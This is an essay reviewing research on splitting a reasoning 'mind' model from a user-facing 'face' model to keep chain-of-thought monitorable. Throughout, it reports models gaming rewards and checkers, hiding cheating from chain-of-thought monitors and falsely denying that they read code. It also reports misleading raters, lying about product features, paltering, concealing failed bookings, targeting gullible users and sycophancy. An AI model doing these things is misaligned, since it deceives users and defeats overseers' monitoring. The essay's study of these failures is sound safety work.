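Because the reward adds its two parts, a total near zero could come from wrong answers or from right answers that kept mentioning the hint, and a company couldn't ship a system that did either. Drori and colleagues describe the result as a loss of performance. One possible cause is the indirect route described above, in which a face that learns to avoid hints may stop using reasoning that depends on one, so the mind gets no reward for reasoning openly. The averages can't confirm this or explain why the same pair of remedies worked so well in the terminal.

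### Whether this counts as obfuscation

A reader of the November post pointed out a problem with the polynomial task. In the hint task, the researchers know that the model used the hint, whatever it wrote, because it couldn't have scored otherwise. In the polynomial task, the bad behaviour is writing the expanded derivative, so if the expanded derivative isn't in the chain of thought, the behaviour hasn't happened and there is nothing for the monitor to miss. The team replied that training on the output had caused a big change in the sort of reasoning the model did, but agreed that this is not an example of obfuscation. They clarified the point in a revision of the paper, though the title still contains "obfuscate".

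That leaves the terminal and the hints, and both are very artificial. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, listed several reservations about the July results:

- the cheat needs little or no reasoning, so the model loses nothing by leaving it out of the text;
- the model could pass only by cheating;
- the judge read an explanation from which the researchers had removed the command, which makes the penalty almost a penalty on reasoning.

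Shah also noted that passing required cheating, so the drop in the pass rate could mean that the penalty had reduced the bad behaviour. The judge's score for the chain of thought had fallen only from about 0.32 to 0.13, which Shah didn't find very alarming.

Marks accepted the caveats but answered the last point with a longer run. The original runs with the judge had lasted 10,000 episodes. After 40,000, the chain-of-thought score had fallen to 0.05 and the pass rate had risen to 87%, so the model was cheating successfully more often than in the shorter runs while mentioning it less. This was a single run, but it weakens the more reassuring interpretation. Marks also said that the team hadn't needed to search for the effect. The two penalised phrases were the first ones they tried, though they went through a few prompts before the judge worked properly. An outside reader spent two hours checking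 the judge code line by line and found no errors.

Tomek Korbak, lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, suggested that a penalty on one word may just make the model less likely to produce that word anywhere, a crude change that wouldn't help it hide anything complicated. The team shared this worry, which was their main reason for trying the judge. Korbak also expected spillover to shrink in larger models with more training in reasoning. Another reader suggested that a four-billion-weight model may hardly distinguish between its chain of thought and its answer, and that if it treats both as "the response", spillover is to be expected. Two of the three November models were larger, but the hint task used Qwen3-4B again. All three came from the Qwen family, and none was close to the frontier.

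In each of these runs, the model left things out or wrote as if it had used a different method, but it never learned a secret code. It didn't need the missing words to finish the task, so Drori and colleagues see no conflict with earlier work showing that models struggle to hide reasoning they depend on. That earlier work is now less reassuring, because in October 2026 Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues reported monitoring failures on hard prediction tasks where the model did need its chain of thought (*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*). They argue that necessity comes in degrees, and found failures at the three lowest of their four levels.

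Drori and colleagues found that whenever the output came to look better and the task reward rose, the chain of thought became less revealing. They advise frontier developers not to assume that grading only outputs keeps reasoning monitorable. That warning seems right, but a handful of puzzles provides little basis for estimating how much spillover occurs in a large commercial model.

### What the split costs

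In the terminal task with the judge, training a mind and a face of equal size took 30% longer than training one model for the same number of episodes, and the team had not tried to speed it up. This is fairly encouraging, given Kokotajlo's earlier view that companies would find a separate face too expensive.

They also gave an upper limit of twice the computation, which a developer would reach by running both models side by side for every piece of text and keeping only the output of whichever one is supposed to be writing. Actual use should be lower. The face can't reuse the mind's stored intermediate results, so it has to process everything the mind has written before it can continue, but only once per handover. The limit doesn't cover memory, which has to hold two full sets of weights. A smaller face would reduce both computation and memory, but neither study reports one.

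Kokotajlo thought summarisers were another reason for optimism, because a company that already runs one has accepted much of the expense and complexity of a face model.

Reward targeting needs no second model, but it does need a reward that arrives in two separate parts, and a user's star rating doesn't.

### What happened to the face

The experiments measured how much the mind model revealed, but not whether the face model became less honest, which is half of the question about relocation.

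In the terminal results, with both remedies and the string match, the mind wrote "verifier" in most attempts and the face almost never did. This fits Kokotajlo's prediction of a candid mind and a discreet face. But a face could avoid the word by calling the program "the script", by giving its answer and stopping, or by telling the user that it had solved the grid. All three would earn the same reward, and only the last would be a lie. To find out which of them the penalty encourages, someone would have to check whether the face's statements are true and compare a penalised face with one trained on the task alone.

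Something like the last case occurred in July. In most attempts under the judge's penalty, the model said it couldn't read the checker's code in the same turn that it read the code. One explanation ends, "Since I can't see the code, I'll solve the problem directly." Runs without the penalty contained no such claims.

A single model almost certainly wrote these denials, rather than a separate face model. Marks and colleagues report them for their "penalty" runs, and elsewhere in the same note they use that label for one-model runs and list "Mind+Face" separately. The denials therefore show that a penalty on appearances can teach a model to make false statements, but not whether a separate face makes more or fewer of them.

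There is still good reason to expect denials from a face model. The denials earned reward through the term P·g₂, and a face trained on the same judge would receive the same term. It might deny things more readily because it hasn't read the file and has only the mind's account, or less readily because that account is frank. Nobody has published the comparison, which would need little more than the November code and a second judge.

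### Evidence from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the two-model runs by December 2026. One reader of the November post tried to reproduce the hint experiment and asked how the judge worked, but posted no results. The newer evidence comes from single models, some far larger than Qwen3-8B, and is relevant to parts of the argument.

The closest thing to a frontier-scale test is OpenAI's accidental grading of chains of thought, which affected GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (OpenAI, 2026) reports no clear loss of monitorability, though it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Direct grading should do more damage than spillover, so the result fits Korbak's guess that large models are less fragile. It doesn't settle the question, because a small amount of accidental grading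 may have less effect than months of deliberate training on what users like.

In *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, Google DeepMind researchers Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) propose a theory that seems at first to rule out spillover. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the chain of thought. In their account, the output reward shapes the model's computation, and only the chain-of-thought reward shapes the words. Monitorability suffers when the two rewards conflict, meaning that a chain of thought can't score well if it describes the computation that earns a high output reward. The researchers trained models on a coin-flip tracking task and a coding task, and the theory correctly predicted which pairs of rewards would make the reasoning opaque.

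Even when nobody intends to reward the chain of thought, the term P·g₁ acts as a reward on it, so a conflict is still possible. In the terminal task, this term favours text that doesn't mention the checker, while the task reward favours reading the checker, which is a conflict in Kaufmann and colleagues' sense. They also limit their theory mainly to reasoning that a model needs to reach the answer, and the cheats in the terminal and hint tasks required little of it. On this reading, the theory is compatible with the spillover results and gives a reason to use reward targeting, which removes this unintended reward.

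Under reward targeting, the mind still receives the task reward, so much depends on what that reward does by itself. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training on automatically checkable tasks can make reasoning more monitorable even when no one aims for this, especially when the training data is varied and includes practice in following instructions. But monitorability often plateaus or declines with longer training.

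Task rewards that are slightly wrong can cause problems even without a penalty on appearances. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) used no such penalty. They trained three open models, the largest of them the 120-billion-weight gpt-oss-120b, and rewarded them for something other than what the prompt asked for. In one task, the model was told to answer within a word limit but rewarded for exceeding it. In another, it was told to compare two responses that people had liked equally but rewarded for preferring the one by Google's Gemini. In a coding task, it was rewarded for programs that passed some of the ten tests but failed at least one.

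The models learned the hacks that the reward favoured. On average, 87% of their outputs were hacks, against 5% for control models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the chain of thought flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the word-limit task, a model would reason about staying within the limit and then write up to three times that length. In the comparison task, it rarely mentioned who had written the responses. A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained evidence of the hack.

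This extends Anwar and colleagues' result with smaller models and is a problem for the strict version of the split. Withholding the penalty protects the mind from one kind of pressure, but a faulty task reward can still gradually make its account less candid, and most task rewards have some fault.

Yan and Hewitt have a partial fix. They gave another language model a sample of outputs and scores from the first training run and had it guess, in a sentence, what the reward favoured. Then they trained again from the start, with that sentence in the prompt for half of the attempts, and taught the model to reason in the same way when the sentence was absent. The monitor then caught 85% of the hacks, and the model sometimes wrote explicitly in its chain of thought that the aim was to produce a buggy solution. False alarms also increased, most of all in the comparison task, where the monitor began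 to flag models trained on the correct reward.

They also ran a check that happens to resemble a mind with an untrained face. They gave chains of thought from the hacking models to the original model, which had never learned the hack, and let it write the output. In the coding task, the ordinary chains of thought had less effect than the blunt ones from the second training run, partly because the original model went back to its own reasoning. But in the word-limit task, the ordinary ones led it to exceed the limit about as often as chains that openly stated the goal, because they listed a great many topics to cover. Such a list doesn't look like misconduct, but a separate model that follows it faithfully will still write an answer that is far too long.

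## Raters persuaded by wrong answers

The two-model experiments didn't measure whether a face trained on appearances becomes less honest. There is more evidence about single models trained on approval, the reward a face would receive. The best-known experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of training on approval. Developers collect human ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to score well on the reward model. Wen and colleagues tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing.

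### Two tasks with known answers

In the reading task, each question was about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) and offered two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, a second model had to solve a hard algorithmic problem in Python. A program counted as correct if it passed every test in the problem's full set, which averaged 34 tests. Both models had about seven billion weights, and the one for reading was Llama 2, from 2023.

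Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose the better of two models' answers. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they based the reward on how they saw people check programs. People typically wrote two or three simple tests, and the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the full set. The correlation between this crude reward and a human rater's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two human raters.

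The team then asked people to judge the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training. For reading, 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

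| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes reading answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

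Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded only correctness. The models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the reward did nothing to improve the explanations, and raters often marked themselves as unsure. One would expect roughly this from a mind trained on the task reward alone, and it explains why a company would want a face.

### How the wrong answers convinced people

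Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. In a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong option with invented economic statistics formatted as quotations, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. It also picked out real sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer. The original model sometimes started an argument for one option and finished with the other, which made the flaw obvious. The trained model argued consistently for its choice, and its fallacies were harder to spot.

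The programming model's incorrect programs became more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so raters gave up on following the logic and relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test. The trained model had never seen the raters' tests, so what it learned from the two easy tests had carried over to tests that people wrote.

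These results don't show that either model represented its answer as false, since a model can learn that a certain style of argument earns reward without doing so. This may be why a lie detector failed on a model trained for approval. Researchers at Anthropic had built the detector, a small classifier (or probe) that reads a model's internal activations, to catch "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. It scored 99.3% on those models, on a scale where 50% is guessing. Wen and colleagues modified and extensively tuned the probe to improve it, but it did little better than guessing on their own approval-trained model. A detector's success on deception planted by researchers is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a face model.

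### The missing passages

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) challenges the experiment. The three researchers went through the code and found that it cut the passages off after about 480 tokens during training. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The reward model received no passage. When the researchers reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time and then argue for it.

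The reading results have a big problem because the model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so there was almost nothing to learn except persuasion. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which could handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

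The repair covered only one of the three settings and involved no human raters. Chandna and colleagues also blame the missing text for all of the reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) in that setting, but one of their runs doesn't fit this. When they cut the passages again and kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompts must have mattered too.

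Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real raters often can't read everything either. That is true of many raters, but the paper hadn't mentioned this, and the reply doesn't explain why the model being trained should also miss most of the passage. The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But most descriptions were complete, and the two tests measured something about correctness. Nobody seems to have repeated that part with human raters.

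The reading figures are still informative about a writer that can't know the truth and a grader that can't check it, but I would no longer use them to estimate what ordinary approval training does. A split system would fix the writer's problem, because the face receives the mind's conclusion, but not the grader's. Chandna and colleagues fixed both at once, so we can't tell from their repair what happens when only the writer is well informed.

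### Chatbots that had the facts

A set of shopping experiments comes much closer to that case. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with seven and eight billion weights as shop assistants. Each chatbot had a table of product features, but the customer, played by a larger language model, could see at most the price and had to ask about the rest. The customer decided what to buy and rated the service before finding out whether the product was suitable, and the team trained the chatbots on those ratings.

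In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested the chatbots on the cheapest product in each scenario, varying what the table recorded about the feature the customer wanted. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the eight-billion-weight model claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the table left the feature blank, its false claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% of cases. The smaller model changed in much the same way.

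Putting the correct answer in the trained model's prompt helped a little, but the model still made a false claim two-thirds of the time. I think this is the most worrying result in any of these studies for the face proposal, because a face would also have the correct answer and learn from people who often can't check what it says.

The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. To measure this, Liang and colleagues compared what the model claimed with what it appeared to believe. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a statement when a researcher puts it as a direct multiple-choice question. Let y be 1 if the model tells the customer that the statement is true, and 0 if it tells the customer that it is false. With r as the correlation between p and y across many statements, the Bullshit Index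 is

BI = 1 − |r|.

An index near 0 means that the model's claims depend closely on its beliefs, and an index near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. Because the formula ignores the sign of r, a model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would score 0, so the index measures indifference to the truth rather than lying. The index rose by 0.285 after approval training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting what it knew, rather than confused about the products.

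They also counted subtler tricks, including paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. They scored customers' purchases from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. Paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 on this scale before training and 0.89 afterwards, which made it the most harmful of the four tricks they tracked. A face that palters could pass a sentence-by-sentence check against the mind's text. I trust these figures less than those for false claims about features, because a language model did the labelling, and when people labelled the same kind of text they hardly agreed with one another.

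The ratings came from a simulated customer, but Liang and colleagues also tried the chatbots on 200 real people. Those who used the approval-trained chatbot rated it 3.74 out of 5 right after the conversation and 2.65 once they learned whether their purchase met their needs. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64%. The team had trained another chatbot on ratings the simulated customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome. Its users rated it 3.69 at first and 3.71 later, and the regret rate was 23%. Both chatbots learned from ratings, so the harm came mostly from collecting the ratings too early.

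### A larger model and a weaker judge

All of these models were small, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a related test at Google DeepMind with a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. It solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged each solution without seeing the chain of thought. The judge had the whole problem, so this experiment doesn't share the missing-passage flaw. Training on the judge's verdicts at first raised the model's accuracy on new problems, to a peak of about 73%. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training the same model to criticise solutions as well as write them kept the judge reliable for much longer.

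Kenton and colleagues rewarded one model for correct answers, and it reached 77%. A strict split should recover some of the difference between that model and one trained on the judge's verdicts, because those verdicts would no longer train the model that solves the problem.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy (2026)* sets out theoretical conditions linking a bias in people's preferences to a trained model that agrees with users too readily.

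### What carries over to a face

Each of these studies trained a single model, so none tested a separate face model. A face would have the same objective, but it would start from a conclusion that another model had already reached, which could make it more or less likely to mislead raters.

Separating the face from the mind could make the face more accurate. Much of the bluffing in the reading task came from a model that did not have the answer, and a face with a good mind behind it would seldom lack one. Where raters can recognise a correct answer, the face can most easily win their approval by passing on the mind's conclusion.

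It could also give the face much better material for persuading people. A face wouldn't need to invent statistics if the mind's pages contained plenty of real ones. In the restaurant case, those pages might include strong takings on Friday nights and a sensible answer to each obvious worry, along with the forecast that the business will close. The face could quote the encouraging parts accurately and leave out the forecast. The shopping results suggest that it often would if people rated the advice on the day they got it.

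A developer could catch that omission by reading the mind's text, but honest mistakes are harder to catch. If the mind's text wrongly predicts that the restaurant will thrive, a face that has learned to make things sound right will make the error more convincing, and comparing the two texts won't reveal it because they agree. Wen and colleagues' raters approved many wrong answers of this sort, for which there is no evidence that the model had the right one.

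How far the results transfer depends partly on size. A larger face would probably persuade better, but it would also make fewer mistakes in reading the mind's text. A small face could still mislead people, since models with seven or eight billion weights did so in both the programming and shopping experiments. These models did not need to plan in writing. When Liang and colleagues prompted several commercial and open models to reason before answering, empty rhetoric and paltering became more common, which is a reason to be wary of giving the face its own chain of thought.

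A face that receives only the mind's conclusion has less to cherry-pick from, but it would have to make up its own supporting argument, as the reading model did. Letting raters see the mind's reasoning would weaken the transfer considerably, because they could notice what the face had left out. But as with summaries, their ratings could then put pressure on that reasoning.

The last difference is how much time and information the raters have. Wen and colleagues' raters were skilled, had an incentive to be right and got three to ten minutes. By contrast, the researchers point out, the people behind crowdsourced ratings are often anonymous and may spend about a minute. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the decline came sooner when the judge had to give a short verdict without reasoning first. A face trained on quick reactions from ordinary users could therefore be worse than these experiments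 suggest. One trained on ratings people give after seeing how the advice turned out should do better, but for the restaurant that would mean waiting two years for the reward.

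## Training on user feedback: simulated users and the GPT-4o update

Quick reactions from ordinary users are also the cheapest approval reward a company can get. Users of a popular chatbot click thumbs-up and thumbs-down for free, and they are the people the company wants to please. But they are asking about their own problems, often tell the model a lot about themselves, and may not see what it did before it answered. A model has much less it can use to win approval from a paid rater who is judging someone else's question.

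Training on such clicks can teach a model sycophancy, concealment and manipulation. Concealment is leaving out or denying something the user would want to know, such as a failed payment. Manipulation is influencing what users believe, want or do in order to get better ratings from them. A single answer can involve all three, but sycophancy and concealment can also occur separately. Comparing the face's answer with the mind's text should work best against concealment, because the mind may have written down the missing fact. It should work less well against flattery about a matter of taste, where the mind may have no firm view for the face to contradict.

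### Four simulated services

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already had safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained the model to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones, until the ratings stopped rising. Their algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each reply, the form in which companies get much of their free feedback.

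| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful habit | Encourage drug use, theft or violence | Sycophancy, and manipulation once it picked its targets |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking | Concealment and manipulation |
| Advice | The user trying something risky and enjoying it | Leave out the dangers and nudge the user towards it | Manipulation, helped by concealment |
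| Politics | Agreeing with the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view | Sycophancy |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion weights. The results from the advice setting are hard to accept as they stand, because the simulation assumed that users who took the risk had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The booking setting doesn't need that assumption, since a user who can't see the error message may be pleased to hear that a failed booking went through.

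This setting is also the most like a mind and face. In a split system, the mind would call the booking tool and write down the error, and the face would decide what to tell the user. If approval alone trains the face, its reward depends on its answer and the user's reaction, not on the mind's text. Suppose users give a false confirmation an average score of 0.9 and an honest apology 0.3. Training will push the face towards the false confirmation, however clearly the mind recorded the error.

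### Learning whom to flatter

In the first therapy runs, Williams and colleagues assumed that every user would reward encouragement to drink or steal, which is unrealistic. They therefore divided the users into a "gameable" group, who rewarded such encouragement, and a larger group who preferred sound advice. Each user came with background notes, which implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

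Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the notes didn't describe the gameable users as gullible. The effect showed little sign of fading as the share of gameable users shrank.

Spot checks could easily miss this. If 2% of users are gameable, a developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no gameable user.

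Whether a face could target users the way the therapy model did depends partly on what it can read. A face with access to the whole conversation and any stored notes about the user would have the same cues as the therapy model. A face that received only the question and the mind's text would have fewer, though a conscientious mind might well write that the user seems lonely and easily persuaded. Nobody seems to have tested whether withholding such details stops a face from picking targets.

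These experiments can be criticized for using only simulated users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence from real ones. The researchers used Claude, Anthropic's model, to classify 1.5 million conversations that users had with Claude during one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude agreed that the user was the target of a conspiracy. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average.

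People who click on feedback buttons aren't typical users, and the study mostly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts seldom show what someone did next. Still, the study supports the assumption that some people approve of answers that are bad for them. But one in 1,300 is far below 2%, and it isn't clear that a model could learn to target such a small group.

### Safety training and filters

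Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

The other was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before each round of training and removed those where the model had behaved harmfully, whatever the user thought of them. The team tried several versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the veto removed much of the bad material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through.

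In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Like paltering, this question contains no false statement that a monitor could catch by comparing it with the mind's text. The monitor would have to identify information that the mind had and the user should have been given.

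Standard tests did no better, as the trained models often scored about the same as the original on two sycophancy benchmarks and a well-known test for toxic language. The sycophancy benchmarks came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, the 2023 Anthropic study that had linked sycophancy to human preference data. With 2% gameable users, the differences disappeared, presumably because the tests contained none of the cues that set off the bad behaviour. Models given the extra safety training scored better on the tests but still gave harmful therapy advice.

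### Excuses in the scratchpad

The models wrote no chain of thought during this training. Afterwards, the researchers took a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users and asked it to reason in a private scratchpad before it replied. They showed it the same user twice, changing only the user's character traits.

When the traits were those of a gameable user, the model's reasoning almost never led it to withhold harmful advice. The reasoning nearly always justified the advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the background notes. It quite often expressed willingness to manipulate or deceive people for their own benefit, and in rare cases it gave a harmful motive without justifying it. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. They read examples rather than counting cases, and they don't claim the written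 reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

This result is some of the better evidence for separating the models. There were no chains of thought for the ratings to reward, yet the ratings changed how the model reasoned later. This looks like parametric spillover, so a mind with its own weights wouldn't pick up the face's rationalizations. But a face that reasons before it writes probably would. Its scratchpad might contain sincere-sounding justifications for every bad answer, so a monitor would do better to rely on the mind's text than on the face's own account.

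### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in 2025. On Thursday 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

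OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written guidelines, and whether users like them. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says that clicks can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

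For example, suppose an honest answer gets 0.2 more reward than a flattering one from the primary signal, but 0.3 less from the clicks. If the two weights add up to 1, the flattering answer gets more total reward once the clicks have over 40% of the weight. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or an experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks, so its explanation remains a plausible guess, though OpenAI is best placed to make one. A face trained only on approval would be the extreme case, with all of the weight on the clicks.

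OpenAI's automated evaluations found no serious problem with the model's behaviour, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. The trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model to do well on. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

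Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training. The training plan is consistent with Liang and colleagues' finding that shopping chatbots did less harm when customers rated them after learning how the purchase had turned out.

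OpenAI describes sycophancy. Neither account reports that the model hid facts it had, or that it singled out susceptible users as the therapy model did. Urging people to act on impulse can harm them as much as manipulation can, but it isn't evidence that the model had learned to change their behaviour to get better ratings. GPT-4o wasn't a reasoning model, so it had no chain of thought to check for a motive. A split system would at least have given OpenAI a second text to read, though on many of these questions even a frank text from the mind might have added little beyond "this is a bad idea".

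### How common it is

Six months later, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than people did. The figure is 49% in the version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts on which the forum had ruled against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human figure is zero because of how the posts were chosen, and Reddit voters can be harsh, so the comparison probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are.

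ELEPHANT, a related benchmark that Myra Cheng and others released in 2025, avoids some of this difficulty by presenting the same moral conflict from each side. In about half of cases, the models told both parties that they were in the right, so the models can't have been applying a consistent standard, even a lenient one.

In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those who used the sycophantic one felt about 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher for quality. If a developer had used those ratings as a reward, training would have favoured the sycophantic chatbot.

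Newer evidence on the effects is less alarming. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a range of economic choices, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then, in some cases, discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted than if they hadn't. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, most of whom had expected the reverse. Participants probably learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its bias. When the chatbot was made much more sycophantic, the benefit almost disappeared.

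Users also slightly disliked the more sycophantic version. This need not contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared a chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial ones with a more critical one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with an extremely sycophantic one. Together, the results suggest that people like roughly as much flattery as they now get. Approval training might therefore not make a face's praise ever more blatant, which is mildly good news, but it would probably not reduce flattery below the present level either.

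Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading chat products as of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. Extra reasoning made little difference in the three models they tested at different levels of reasoning effort. A mind that reasons at length may therefore still give the face a one-sided set of arguments.

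Individual models differ a great deal. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models become sycophantic when they have stored memories about the user. OpenAI had noticed that such memories could worsen sycophancy in some cases. GPT-5.2 failed 36% of the cases on the first attempt, compared with 69.5% for GPT-4o, 76% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 99% for Grok 4. GPT-5.2's figure rose to 59% when a case counted as a failure if the model failed at least one of three attempts.

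Rates in everyday use look lower. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. The overall rate was twice as high when the user pushed back against Claude's first answer.

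### Better rewards

Developers can reduce sycophancy by training against it. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy in realistic conversations and used the score as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the model that replaced it (lower is better). In early trials on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

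OpenAI used a similar approach to train the reasoning version of GPT-5 against concealment. It gave the model tasks it could not complete, for example by disabling its tools or removing an image the question was about, and rewarded it for admitting this. In a test with broken browsing tools, the model answered deceptively 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3, the previous reasoning model. With missing images, the rates were 9% and 87%. This training resembles Williams and colleagues' booking problem with the reward reversed, so that the model gained by mentioning the error.

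Anthropic took a similar approach to relationship advice. It built artificial conversations in which people pushed back or told only their side, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the replies against the company's written principles. After this training, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test that continued real conversations where earlier models had given in. Anthropic says many other things changed between the two models, so it can't say how much the new training contributed. The same caution applies to GPT-5.

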